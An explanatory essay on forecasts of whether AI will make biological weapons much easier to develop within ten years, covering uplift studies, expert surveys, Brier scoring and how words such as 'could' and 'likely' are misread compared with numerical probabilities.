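# How likely AI is to make biological weapons much easier to develop within ten years, and how experts express the odds

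## What is being estimated

A biological weapon is a microbe, virus or toxin used deliberately to cause disease or death. Nearly every state has renounced such weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and terrorists have seldom managed to use them. Advances in artificial intelligence have led many biologists and security experts to ask how long that will last. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks. In September 2026 one of those companies, Anthropic, described five cases in which scientists had used its chatbot, Claude, for biology that could be misused. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the company had blocked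 these uses voluntarily, with no law requiring it to.

The claim that AI will make biological weapons much easier to develop is hard to turn into a number because it could refer to what a chatbot can explain, what a person can do in a laboratory with that explanation, or whether an epidemic breaks out. A forecaster could reasonably give these very different odds.

### Why biological attacks have been rare

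*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) draws on a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Only one of them, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed anyone, and five people died. *From pandemics to preparedness* reports 33 attacks from 1970 through 2019. Such totals can easily differ because one compiler may include a hoax or threat that another leaves out. The record includes no deadly epidemic started by terrorists, so nobody can estimate the chance of one just by counting past cases.

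Lack of knowledge partly explains this rarity, because the relevant science is technical and scattered through specialist literature. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can explain, plan and troubleshoot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that these models let novices find and understand such information faster than they could with internet searches alone, although much of it is already online.

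Knowing how a biological weapon is made is not enough to make one, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that people acquire by repeating it and making mistakes. A language model can supply some of this by answering questions while an experiment is failing. Experts disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge still provides. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports from interviews with veteran practitioners that biological weapons are difficult to make, and that near-term AI may change this less than people suppose. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on the inexperience of would-be attackers.

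An attacker also needs a laboratory, equipment and materials, which software cannot provide, and has to work for a long time without making a colleague or supplier suspicious. Two experts gave Olvera rough estimates of how many people in American universities have both the skill and the access. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000, and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice the lab in use at night. Their estimates differ about a hundredfold on a question about the present, and forecasts for 2036 start from that uncertainty.

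Intent also matters. Olvera's interviewees consider biological agents poor weapons because an attacker cannot aim or time a virus, and for almost any practical goal a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI also helps plan those other attacks, so it does not necessarily make biological weapons the more attractive choice. This reasoning fits attackers with ordinary political aims, but it applies less to the rare person who wants mass death for its own sake and sees no drawback in an uncontrollable weapon.

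### Language models and biological design tools

The AI systems in question include biological design tools as well as chatbots. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes chatbots from these tools, which learn from biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and propose new molecules or sequences. Scientists use them to develop vaccines and treatments. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, almost as many of them released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

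Sandbrink worried mainly that language models lower barriers, so that more people reach a capability experts already have. Design tools matter more for what experts call the ceiling of harm, because they might let the most skilled people make something worse than anyone can make now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a summary of a roundtable of more than 50 specialists, calls these effects diffusion and amplification. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and signed by several dozen scientists and policy experts, makes a similar distinction. It describes lower barriers as "likely" but says only that a higher ceiling "could" come about.

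The evidence on amplification is early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first AI-generated design for the whole genome of a virus, one that infects bacteria and not people, but notes that many AI-generated designs fail when researchers test them. The tools are also becoming harder to separate, because AI agents with a chat interface can now operate design software for someone who could not use it alone.

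Anyone making an estimate has to decide which effect to count. Diffusion is measured by how many people try and what share succeed, and an experiment with beginners can help estimate this. Such an experiment gives almost no information about amplification, which might involve a few experts or a government programme and would lead to a worse outcome, perhaps without more attempts.

### Three claims that people run together

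Much of the confusion in public argument comes from switching between three claims. The capability claim is that AI becomes able to give useful help with the science. The development claim is that this help lets people who try to make a weapon succeed more often or more quickly. The attack claim is that somebody then uses a weapon, perhaps starting an epidemic.

The capability claim is close to settled, at least for advice. In 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of the experts who took the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. But good advice from a model doesn't guarantee that the person using it will succeed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argued that the evidence at the time didn't support the popular fears, and urged researchers to study the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and facilities, before drawing conclusions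 about danger. Models have improved a great deal since, but that advice still applies to stronger models.

An invented forecaster shows how far apart the odds can lie. She is 95% sure that AI will soon match specialists at laboratory troubleshooting. If it does, she gives a 60% chance that a novice with AI will be at least twice as likely to complete the difficult work as a novice without it. The chance that both things happen is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. She puts the risk of a deliberate epidemic at 1% a year if both happen and at 0.3% a year otherwise. Her overall figure is then

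0.57 × 1% + 0.43 × 0.3% ≈ 0.7% a year.

So she is nearly certain about capability, considers development rather more likely than not, and is more than 99% confident that any given year will pass without such an epidemic. These views are consistent with each other and with being alarmed, because her estimate of the yearly risk is more than double the 0.3% she would give if AI made no difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that o3 had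 already done so. A reader can accept both that finding and the 1.5% estimate and still expect no such epidemic in 2028.

The likelihood of an attack does not rise in proportion to how much easier weapons become to develop. In a later survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents expected that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

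These surveys estimate the probability of an epidemic, which is a different question from whether AI will make biological weapons much easier to develop. It is therefore a mistake to quote 1.5% as the chance that AI makes weapons easier to develop, or to cite a high test score as the chance of an attack.

### Easier than what?

Researchers measure "easier" as uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task with AI than with other available means. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks the stricter question of whether a novice can use AI to perform laboratory tasks they "could not otherwise perform".

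Uplift can be measured as a ratio or a difference, and which group gains more can depend on which is used. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%, and the share of doctorate holders in laboratory biology who can do so from about 20% to 40%. The graduates gain more as a ratio (elevenfold against twofold), but the doctorate holders gain more in percentage points (20 against 10). Whether AI "mainly helps novices" depends on the measure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the question as still debated.

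Estimates of how much AI helps depend as much on what it is compared with as on what is measured. Most studies compare AI with the internet alone, a condition that now takes some effort to create. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with or without language models, and had to block the models on the second group's computers and network. They also blocked email and messaging for everyone, so that no human expert could help. They found that mid-2025 models gave at most a modest benefit. The same models might have looked much better compared with a single textbook, or much worse compared with a patient tutor.

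Last year's AI is another possible baseline, but it can hide how much improvement accumulates. Suppose each year's models make a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous year's did. Each annual improvement looks small, but after five years the total is 1.3⁵, or about 3.7 times. Any statement about uplift should therefore include the date of the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the records of that trial and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

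A ten-year forecast also needs a baseline. "Much easier by 2036" could mean much easier than in a world without AI, or much easier than in 2026, when people already have AI to help them. If AI in 2026 already provides most of the help it will provide by 2036, the answer is "yes" against the first baseline and "not by much" against the second.

The measured effect of AI also depends on the kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This effect is far clearer than the one in the laboratory trial, but the tasks were done entirely at a computer. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable warned against assuming that impressive answers will lead to success in the laboratory, or that today's bottlenecks will last.

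### Reading and scoring the forecasts

Most published figures are annual risks, the probability that an event happens in a given year. If the annual risk is 0.3%, the chance of at least one event in a decade is 1 − 0.997¹⁰, or about 3%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the chance is about 14%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when the technology behind it changes every few months.

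The 1.5% is also a conditional probability, the chance of one event assuming that another has happened. It does not isolate the effect of that other event. A forecaster told to suppose that AI matches top virologists by early 2026 will also assume that AI is advancing quickly in general, and may raise their risk estimate for that reason as well.

Groups usually report a median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. Suppose five forecasters say 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the average is about 2.3%, mostly because of the 10% answer. The median keeps one extreme answer from deciding the result, but it also hides that one forecaster thought the risk was much higher.

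A 90% interval is the range that a forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Righetti puts the present annual risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15%, with an interval from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold range. The Forecasting Research Institute instead reports a 95% confidence interval for the group's median, or middle answer. This interval shows how much the median might change with another sample of experts, so it can be narrow even when every expert is very unsure.

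The Brier score is the usual way to grade a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Brier scores, where zero is perfect, barely distinguish between forecasts of rare events. If 2028 passes without an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one of 1.5% scores 0.000225. Both scores are almost perfect, even though one forecaster thought the danger was five times as great, and it would take many decades of such years to tell which was more accurate. Questions about capability and uplift can be settled much sooner. Most participants in the institute's survey did not expect AI to match the top virologists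 until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. Someone who had given that a 10% chance would have scored 0.81.

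## What listeners hear in words such as "could" and "likely"

Most public statements about AI and biological weapons give no numerical probability, so nobody can score their accuracy. They use verbal probabilities, which are words or phrases such as "possible" or "likely". Intelligence officers noticed in the 1950s that readers take the same word to mean very different odds, and psychologists have since measured the differences.

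In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the text, answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This troubled him more than the official's misreading, because the members had worked on the sentence together and believed that they agreed.

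A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. President Kennedy had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told the president in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Nobody can know whether "30%" would have stopped the invasion, but Kennedy resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubts more clearly, and the general still regretted in 1977 not insisting on figures.

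Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant about 7%, give or take 5 points. He had first tried eleven phrases but dropped that version because the evidence did not justify such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them.

Kent deliberately left "possible" off his list. He wanted analysts to save it, along with "could", "may" and "might", for important events whose odds they could not estimate. Under his rule, "AI could help someone build a weapon" does not express a probability. It means that the event is neither certain nor impossible, and that somebody should perhaps plan for it. The rule works only if readers know it, and Kent admitted that using "possible" too often would weaken the word's effect.

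### How far the readings spread

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Kent's colleague David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they took 41 such expressions to mean. He counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people answered within ten percentage points of the most common answer. "Probably" met that standard, with 90% of analysts answering within ten points of 75%. "Could" and "possibly" did not, with 60% and 53% of analysts that close to the most common answer. Analysts write for policy officers, who tended to take the expressions to mean lower odds than analysts did.

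Most later surveys were small. The largest open data set the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski could find covered just over a hundred people, so he built an online quiz (*There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*). In 2026 he released the results, which include more than 150,000 judgements from over 5,000 people. Each person compared ten pairs of phrases and then gave a number from 0% to 100% for each of 19 phrases, shown in random order (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated how the answers were spread. The last column below leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

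| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Remote chance | 5% | 1–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

People interpret "likely" more consistently than "could happen." Two people who use "likely" may differ by 25 points, but both usually mean that the event is more probable than not. With "could happen," some people hear about one chance in seven and others hear better than even. The typical reader hears something like 40%, although Kent wanted readers to treat "could" as a refusal to give odds. When experts write, as in the NTI statement, that AI will "likely" lower barriers to biological weapons and "could" raise the ceiling of harm, many readers will therefore take the second claim to be about half as probable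 as the first, which the signatories may not have intended.

Even "almost no chance", the lowest phrase in the table, suggests about 2%, nearly seven times the 0.3% that experts gave for a human-caused epidemic in 2028. People seldom think in tenths of a percent. Kucharski found that more than half of all answers were multiples of ten, almost a third ended in five, and one person in five rounded every answer.

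These people were volunteers, mostly native English speakers living in Britain or the United States, and they judged the phrases without context. A reader who sees "could" next to "deadly epidemic" may well think of a lower number. Wark tested the effect of context by placing some of his phrases in sentences from real intelligence reports, and the most common answers moved by no more than ten points. But he used only one sentence for each phrase, and none concerned a very rare catastrophe.

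A median of 40% or 50% can also mislead because some of the people surveyed may not have meant that the odds were close to even. When someone gave a range, Wark recorded its midpoint, so an answer of 10% to 90% for "possible" became 50%. Kucharski's quiz accepted only single numbers, and some people who answered 40% or 50% for "could happen" may have meant that they had no idea how likely it was.

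### Why "can" and "could" point to the extreme

Surveys like these measure what probability a word conveys. Karl Halvor Teigen, a Norwegian psychologist, and several colleagues instead studied which outcome people choose when they have to use the word. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, showed people how long a set of laptop batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to write natural sentences with "can" or "will". People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5, the top of the range, which few batteries reached.

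Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, repeated the test with "possible" and "certain". Fifty participants recruited online in the United States saw bar charts of battery life, weight loss on a diet and the shrinkage of jeans, in which the middle value was the most common and the extremes were rare. Between 73% and 77% of participants completed "it is possible that" with the maximum, and a similar share completed "it is certain that" with the minimum. In these studies, the extreme values typically made up only 5% to 10% of cases. But when the same researchers asked 43 Norwegian students what probability a speaker has in mind when saying it is possible that a battery will last three hours, the average answer was 53%.

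A speaker can call an outcome with a 10% chance "possible" and leave the listener thinking the chance is about 50%. This happens even when the speaker and listener are the same person. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which participants chose a sea-level rise of 45 cm as "possible" from a chart that gave it a frequency of 10%. The same participants later estimated its probability at 50%.

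One explanation is that speakers mean "up to". When Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon let participants add a qualifier, more than 70% added "up to" to the "possible" sentences. "It is possible that the battery will last up to 3.5 hours" is a sensible way to describe the whole range without exaggerating. But speakers often leave the qualifier out, and the later experiments by Juanchich and colleagues suggest that listeners do not infer it. Only a minority read a prediction as the upper or lower limit of a range, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the rest.

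The same thing can happen with the sentence "AI could be very helpful to someone making a biological weapon". Suppose a biologist has thought about how much AI will help a novice by 2036 and holds these views:

| Amount of help | Her probability |
|---|---|
| None worth mentioning | 15% |
| A little | 30% |
| A moderate amount | 30% |
| A lot | 15% |
| Very helpful | 10% |

If a journalist asks the expert what AI *could* do, she will probably name the outcome in the last row. A reader who takes "could" to mean a 40% chance will then think that outcome four times as likely as she does. If the journalist had asked what she expected AI to do, she would have said it would help a little or a moderate amount. Both answers are true to her beliefs, but they would lead to very different headlines.

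"Very helpful" also leaves the amount of help unspecified. In Wark's survey, about a third of respondents refused to put a figure on "significant" or "substantial". Two experts could both agree with the sentence about AI while one sees a 10% chance that novices become twenty times as likely to succeed and the other sees a 60% chance that they become twice as likely. They would disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, much as Kent's board did over Yugoslavia.

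The gap may be wider when the sentence describes a harm. Filkukova and Teigen, in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, asked people how often the effects of cosmetics, drugs and other products occur. When told that harmful side effects "can" happen, people judged them to be more frequent than the intended benefits. Biological weapons are also harmful, but they are very different from consumer products, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with them.

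In a 2023 paper by Juanchich and colleagues, however, 114 British residents chose both the probability phrase and the outcome, and only about 15% of the usable sentences described an extreme. Most people predicted the most common outcome. The tendency to describe extremes therefore comes from particular words, such as "can" and "possible", rather than from a general preference for dramatic outcomes. An interviewer can avoid much of it by asking what is most likely. Participants still overestimated how often their chosen outcome would occur, so changing the wording does not remove every error.

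The same researchers found that people considered extreme predictions as correct as middling ones, but less useful and more interesting. This may help explain why "could" remains so common in news reports. When Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon replaced "possible" with percentages, people did not show the same preference for extremes.

### What accuracy is lost when numbers become words

Vague words lose useful information only if experts can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. Forecasters answered in percentages, so the researchers could calculate a Brier score for each forecast, then recalculate it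 after making the forecast vaguer.

Researchers made forecasts vaguer by dividing the scale from 0% to 100% into categories and moving each forecast to the middle of its category. Using two categories corresponds to phrases such as "we judge that", from which a reader learns only which way the writer leans. Using three corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and using seven corresponds to the lists of phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend.

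The average error rose by 31% with two categories, by 12% with three, by about 2% with seven equal categories, and by only 0.7% with the seven unequal categories in current American guidance. Using a well-defined list of seven phrases therefore made the typical forecaster only slightly less accurate.

Superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's participants, lost far more. Two categories raised their average error by 562%, and the current American list raised it by 6%. For untrained people working alone, the figures were 15% and 0.5%. The very large percentages arise partly because superforecasters' errors were small to begin with. If a superforecaster gives an event a 3% chance and it does not happen, her Brier score is 0.03² = 0.0009. Two categories turn her 3% into 25%, and her score becomes 0.25² = 0.0625, about seventy times as bad. The median increase for superforecasters, 142%, is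 a better guide to the usual loss than the average.

Friedman and colleagues also worked out how many categories each person could use before extra detail stopped improving accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about eleven. Forecasters with an hour of training in probability could use more than those without it, and so could people who worked in teams. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for overall accuracy. Kent had divided his colleagues into "mathematicians", who wanted defined odds, and "poets", who thought the effort hopeless. These results suggest that poets could learn to make finer distinctions between probabilities.

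Rounding very small probabilities had mixed effects. The lowest of the seven equal categories ran from 0% to 14%, so every forecast in it became about 7%. This raised superforecasters' average error by 86%, which means that their distinctions between, say, 2% and 10% contained real information. For all forecasters together, the average error rose by 3.4%, but the median error fell slightly. Under a different scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median for all forecasters. Many people who said 0% or 1% had evidently been too confident, so moving their forecasts up to 7% improved their scores.

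This is a reason to be careful with a figure like 0.3% from someone who has no forecasting record. It does not show that 0.3% is wrong, or that nobody can tell it from 1.5%. About three-quarters of the tournament forecasts were multiples of five, and people made them on average 76 days before the question closed, so the data provide almost no evidence about differences below 1% or forecasts ten years ahead.

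The study probably understates the harm of using words in practice, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that a reader would take "likely" to mean the exact middle of the official range. As the table above shows, Kucharski's participants' interpretations would have spread across 25 points or more.

### Official scales and the bottom of the range

Like Kent, governments and scientific bodies have tried to solve the problem by giving the words fixed meanings. American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), and British agencies use a "probability yardstick". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has its own scale.

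| US, ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
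| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The three scales disagree. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to an American or British analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. Readers do not always agree with the scales either. The British scale caps "realistic possibility" at 50%, but the median participant in Kucharski's quiz put the phrase at 60%. None of the scales includes "could". Teigen (2023), in a review of this research, points out that IPCC reports still use "can" and "could" repeatedly, so the rules don't cover the most ambiguous words.

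For biological weapons, the main difficulty is with the small probabilities at the top of the table. The surveyed experts put the chance of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists. Both are a "remote chance" on the British yardstick. On the American scale, 1.5% is "remote" and 0.3% falls below the lowest band, which starts at 1%, though in practice an analyst would have to call it "remote" too. An official who saw only these words could conclude that AI had not changed the risk. Yet for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the first figure implies an average of 300 deaths a year and the second 1,500.

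On the IPCC scale, 0.3% is "exceptionally unlikely" and 1.5% is not. But the scale's bands overlap, so a writer could correctly call both "very unlikely". The scale also has no term that separates 1.5% from 7.5%, which is another fivefold difference.

The choice of period can matter as much as the choice of scale. The same two annual risks get one phrase when the question covers a single year, but over a decade they come to about 3% and 14%, which an American analyst would call "remote" and "very unlikely".

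Intelligence agencies designed their scales for questions such as whether a government will fall, where most of the interesting answers lie between 10% and 90%. People who work with small risks use different cutoffs. Teigen cites a scale for medical risks, proposed in 1996, on which anything above 1% is "high" and anything from 0.01% to 1% is "moderate". That scale separates 0.3% from 1.5%, but it makes a 1.5% risk "high" to a health official and "remote" to an intelligence analyst. Students and even doctors usually take "high risk" to mean 40% to 50%.

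### What words do better

The argument for using words is that numbers can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. America's National Intelligence Council once explained that it avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". A forecast of 1.5% looks like a measurement, even if it is the median of a few dozen people's guesses. Psychologists have proposed that a statement's precision should match the quality of its evidence. By that standard, "possible" may suit a poorly understood danger better than a precise percentage.

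Still, even when the evidence is vague, a numerical range is better than a vague word. Readers can't tell from "could" whether the speaker has studied the matter and settled on 10%, or hasn't studied it and would accept anything from 1% to 60%. A range can show the difference. "Between 0.1% and 5%, and I have little to go on" is as modest as "possible" and much harder to misread.

Words also draw attention to either the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't, and they do this more clearly than numbers. Teigen describes an experiment about a woman with migraine who was considering a new and disputed treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all of them said she should try it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did, although people assign both phrases a probability of around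 30% to 35%. In a third group, who saw only a number, 58% were in favour.

The choice of phrase conveys a recommendation that the reader may not notice. This may be useful to a doctor who wants to give advice, but it is a hazard for someone trying to report a risk. "There is some possibility that AI will help a novice make a weapon" encourages readers to act, while "it is quite uncertain whether AI will help a novice make a weapon" encourages them to wait. An advocate on either side can choose the phrase that favors their position without saying anything false.

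Critics of numbers also fear that officials who see a percentage will become too confident and act rashly. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals, reported in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who received the chances as numbers were less willing to support a risky action than those who received them as words, and more willing to gather further information first. But when the professionals had to make the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among those with the worst judgement. Numbers thus seem safer for people reading estimates than for people making them, which is an argument for training forecasters and checking their records.

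### Words and numbers together

Many researchers recommend giving both the phrase and a numerical range, as in "likely (55–80%)". The best evidence comes from climate science. David Budescu and colleagues, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), tested the IPCC's phrases on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, for both likely and unlikely events. Their answers moved closer to the official meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. The IPCC had always printed its definitions, but readers had to look them up, and Kent had already doubted that a glossary at the back of a report would be enough.

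However, printing the official range beside the word does not help with very small risks, because "remote (1–5%)" does not distinguish 0.3% from 1.5% any better than "remote" does. The writer has to give the estimate itself, preferably with its uncertainty range and a comparison, for example "about 1.5% in 2028, against 0.3% without this advance in AI".

The word beside the number still matters. In another experiment that Teigen reports, people read that a medical procedure led to complications in 2 patients out of 1,000. They judged the complications to be worse when this same rate was described as a high risk than when it was described as a low one. That rate, 0.2%, is close to the experts' figure for an epidemic in 2028, and the adjective chosen for such a figure considerably affects how alarming it sounds.

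## Turning a claim into a question with an answer

Replacing "could" with a percentage achieves little if the rest of the sentence stays vague. For example, nobody could check the claim that "there is a 40% chance that AI will help people make biological weapons." A checkable forecast has to specify who gets the help, with what task, how much help they get, compared with what, by when, and how likely this is. Public statements about AI and biological weapons nearly always leave out some of these details.

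### Five statements and what they leave open

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee about six months of tests that his company had run with biosecurity experts. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) reported that AI could already supply some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added suitable safeguards.

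The signatories of the July 2025 NTI statement gave a rough timeframe for their warning, writing that without sufficient safeguards, the misuse of AI to design something worse than nature has produced "could be feasible within the next few years".

Two reports from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) questioned three chatbots from 2024 about a laboratory procedure and concluded that such models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that no available biological design tool could design a new virus, and that physically producing a design remained a serious obstacle.

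In 2026 the news site Axios reported that almost every AI leader its journalists asked in private named a killer pathogen as their worst fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes this as "simply a plausible one" rather than "a likely scenario".

| | Amodei | NTI | Brent and McKelvey | National Academies | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A wider range of actors | Malicious actors | Motivated users | Users of design tools | A "bad actor" |
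| What task | The missing steps towards a large attack | Designing, building and using an agent | Developing a weapon | Designing a new virus | Creating a deadly pathogen |
| Compared with | Search engines and textbooks | Having no AI tools | Not stated | Design without AI | Not stated |
| How much | "All" the missing pieces | "Significantly" faster and more effective | Enough to guide them | Not enough to do it | Not stated |
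| By when | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | "Next few years", for the higher ceiling only | Already | Early 2025 | Before defences are ready |
| How likely | "Substantial risk" | "Likely" and "could" | Stated as fact | Stated as fact | "Plausible" |

Amodei was more specific than most speakers. He named a comparison and gave a date, and the main thing he left out was the size of the "substantial risk". Either a 10% or a 60% chance that many more people could carry out a large biological attack would surely be substantial. His forecast also applied only if developers did not add safeguards, so if they do add them, it can't be proved wrong whether or not the danger appears.

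The Axios article cites a study in which 272 researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities at 12% by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. Readers can't take 12% as the meaning of "plausible" in the question about a pathogen, because the study covered a broader set of events. It counted anything that caused more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify.

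A claim with no date can be impossible to refute. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) claim a "broad consensus" that motivated people of average expertise are "highly likely" to get significant help from future models in several fields, including the creation of new pathogens. They are unusually clear about who gets the help, but they set no end date for "future models". If the models of 2030 give no such help, the claim could still be true of later ones.

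### Agreeing by accident and disagreeing by accident

When a claim leaves details such as its probability unspecified, people with very different beliefs can endorse it. Suppose two people sign a statement that AI-enabled misuse "could be feasible within the next few years". One thinks the chance of this by 2030 is 0.2%, and the other thinks it is 20%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both can sign honestly because "could" only means that the chance isn't zero.

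A gap of that size can arise even between people who hold the same beliefs about AI and biology. Suppose a biologist reads "AI could help people make biological weapons" broadly, to mean that by 2036 AI will give somebody, trained or untrained, measurable help with the laboratory work. She puts this at 80%. If the person has to be a novice, she says 40%. If the help also has to make that novice at least ten times as likely to succeed, she says 8%, and if all this has to happen by the end of 2028, 0.8%. A colleague with the same beliefs who took the narrowest reading would say 0.8% where she first said 80%, and the two might argue about biology without noticing that they disagree only about what the sentence means.

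Two reports from 2025 address different questions, so their findings are compatible and an official should not cite one to rebut the other. In the RAND report, Brent and McKelvey asked whether a chatbot could talk somebody through work that scientists already know how to do. The National Academies committee asked whether specialised tools could design something new, and it excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The committee also used no classified information and did not intend its report as a threat assessment.

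RAND's publications also seem to conflict. In 2024 RAND reported that the language models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of a biological attack. That study compared plans people had made with and without a language model, whereas Brent and McKelvey judged the accuracy of newer models' guidance. Chatbots can give accurate guidance and still add little to what a determined person would have found anyway, so the two results differ in their point of comparison as well as their date.

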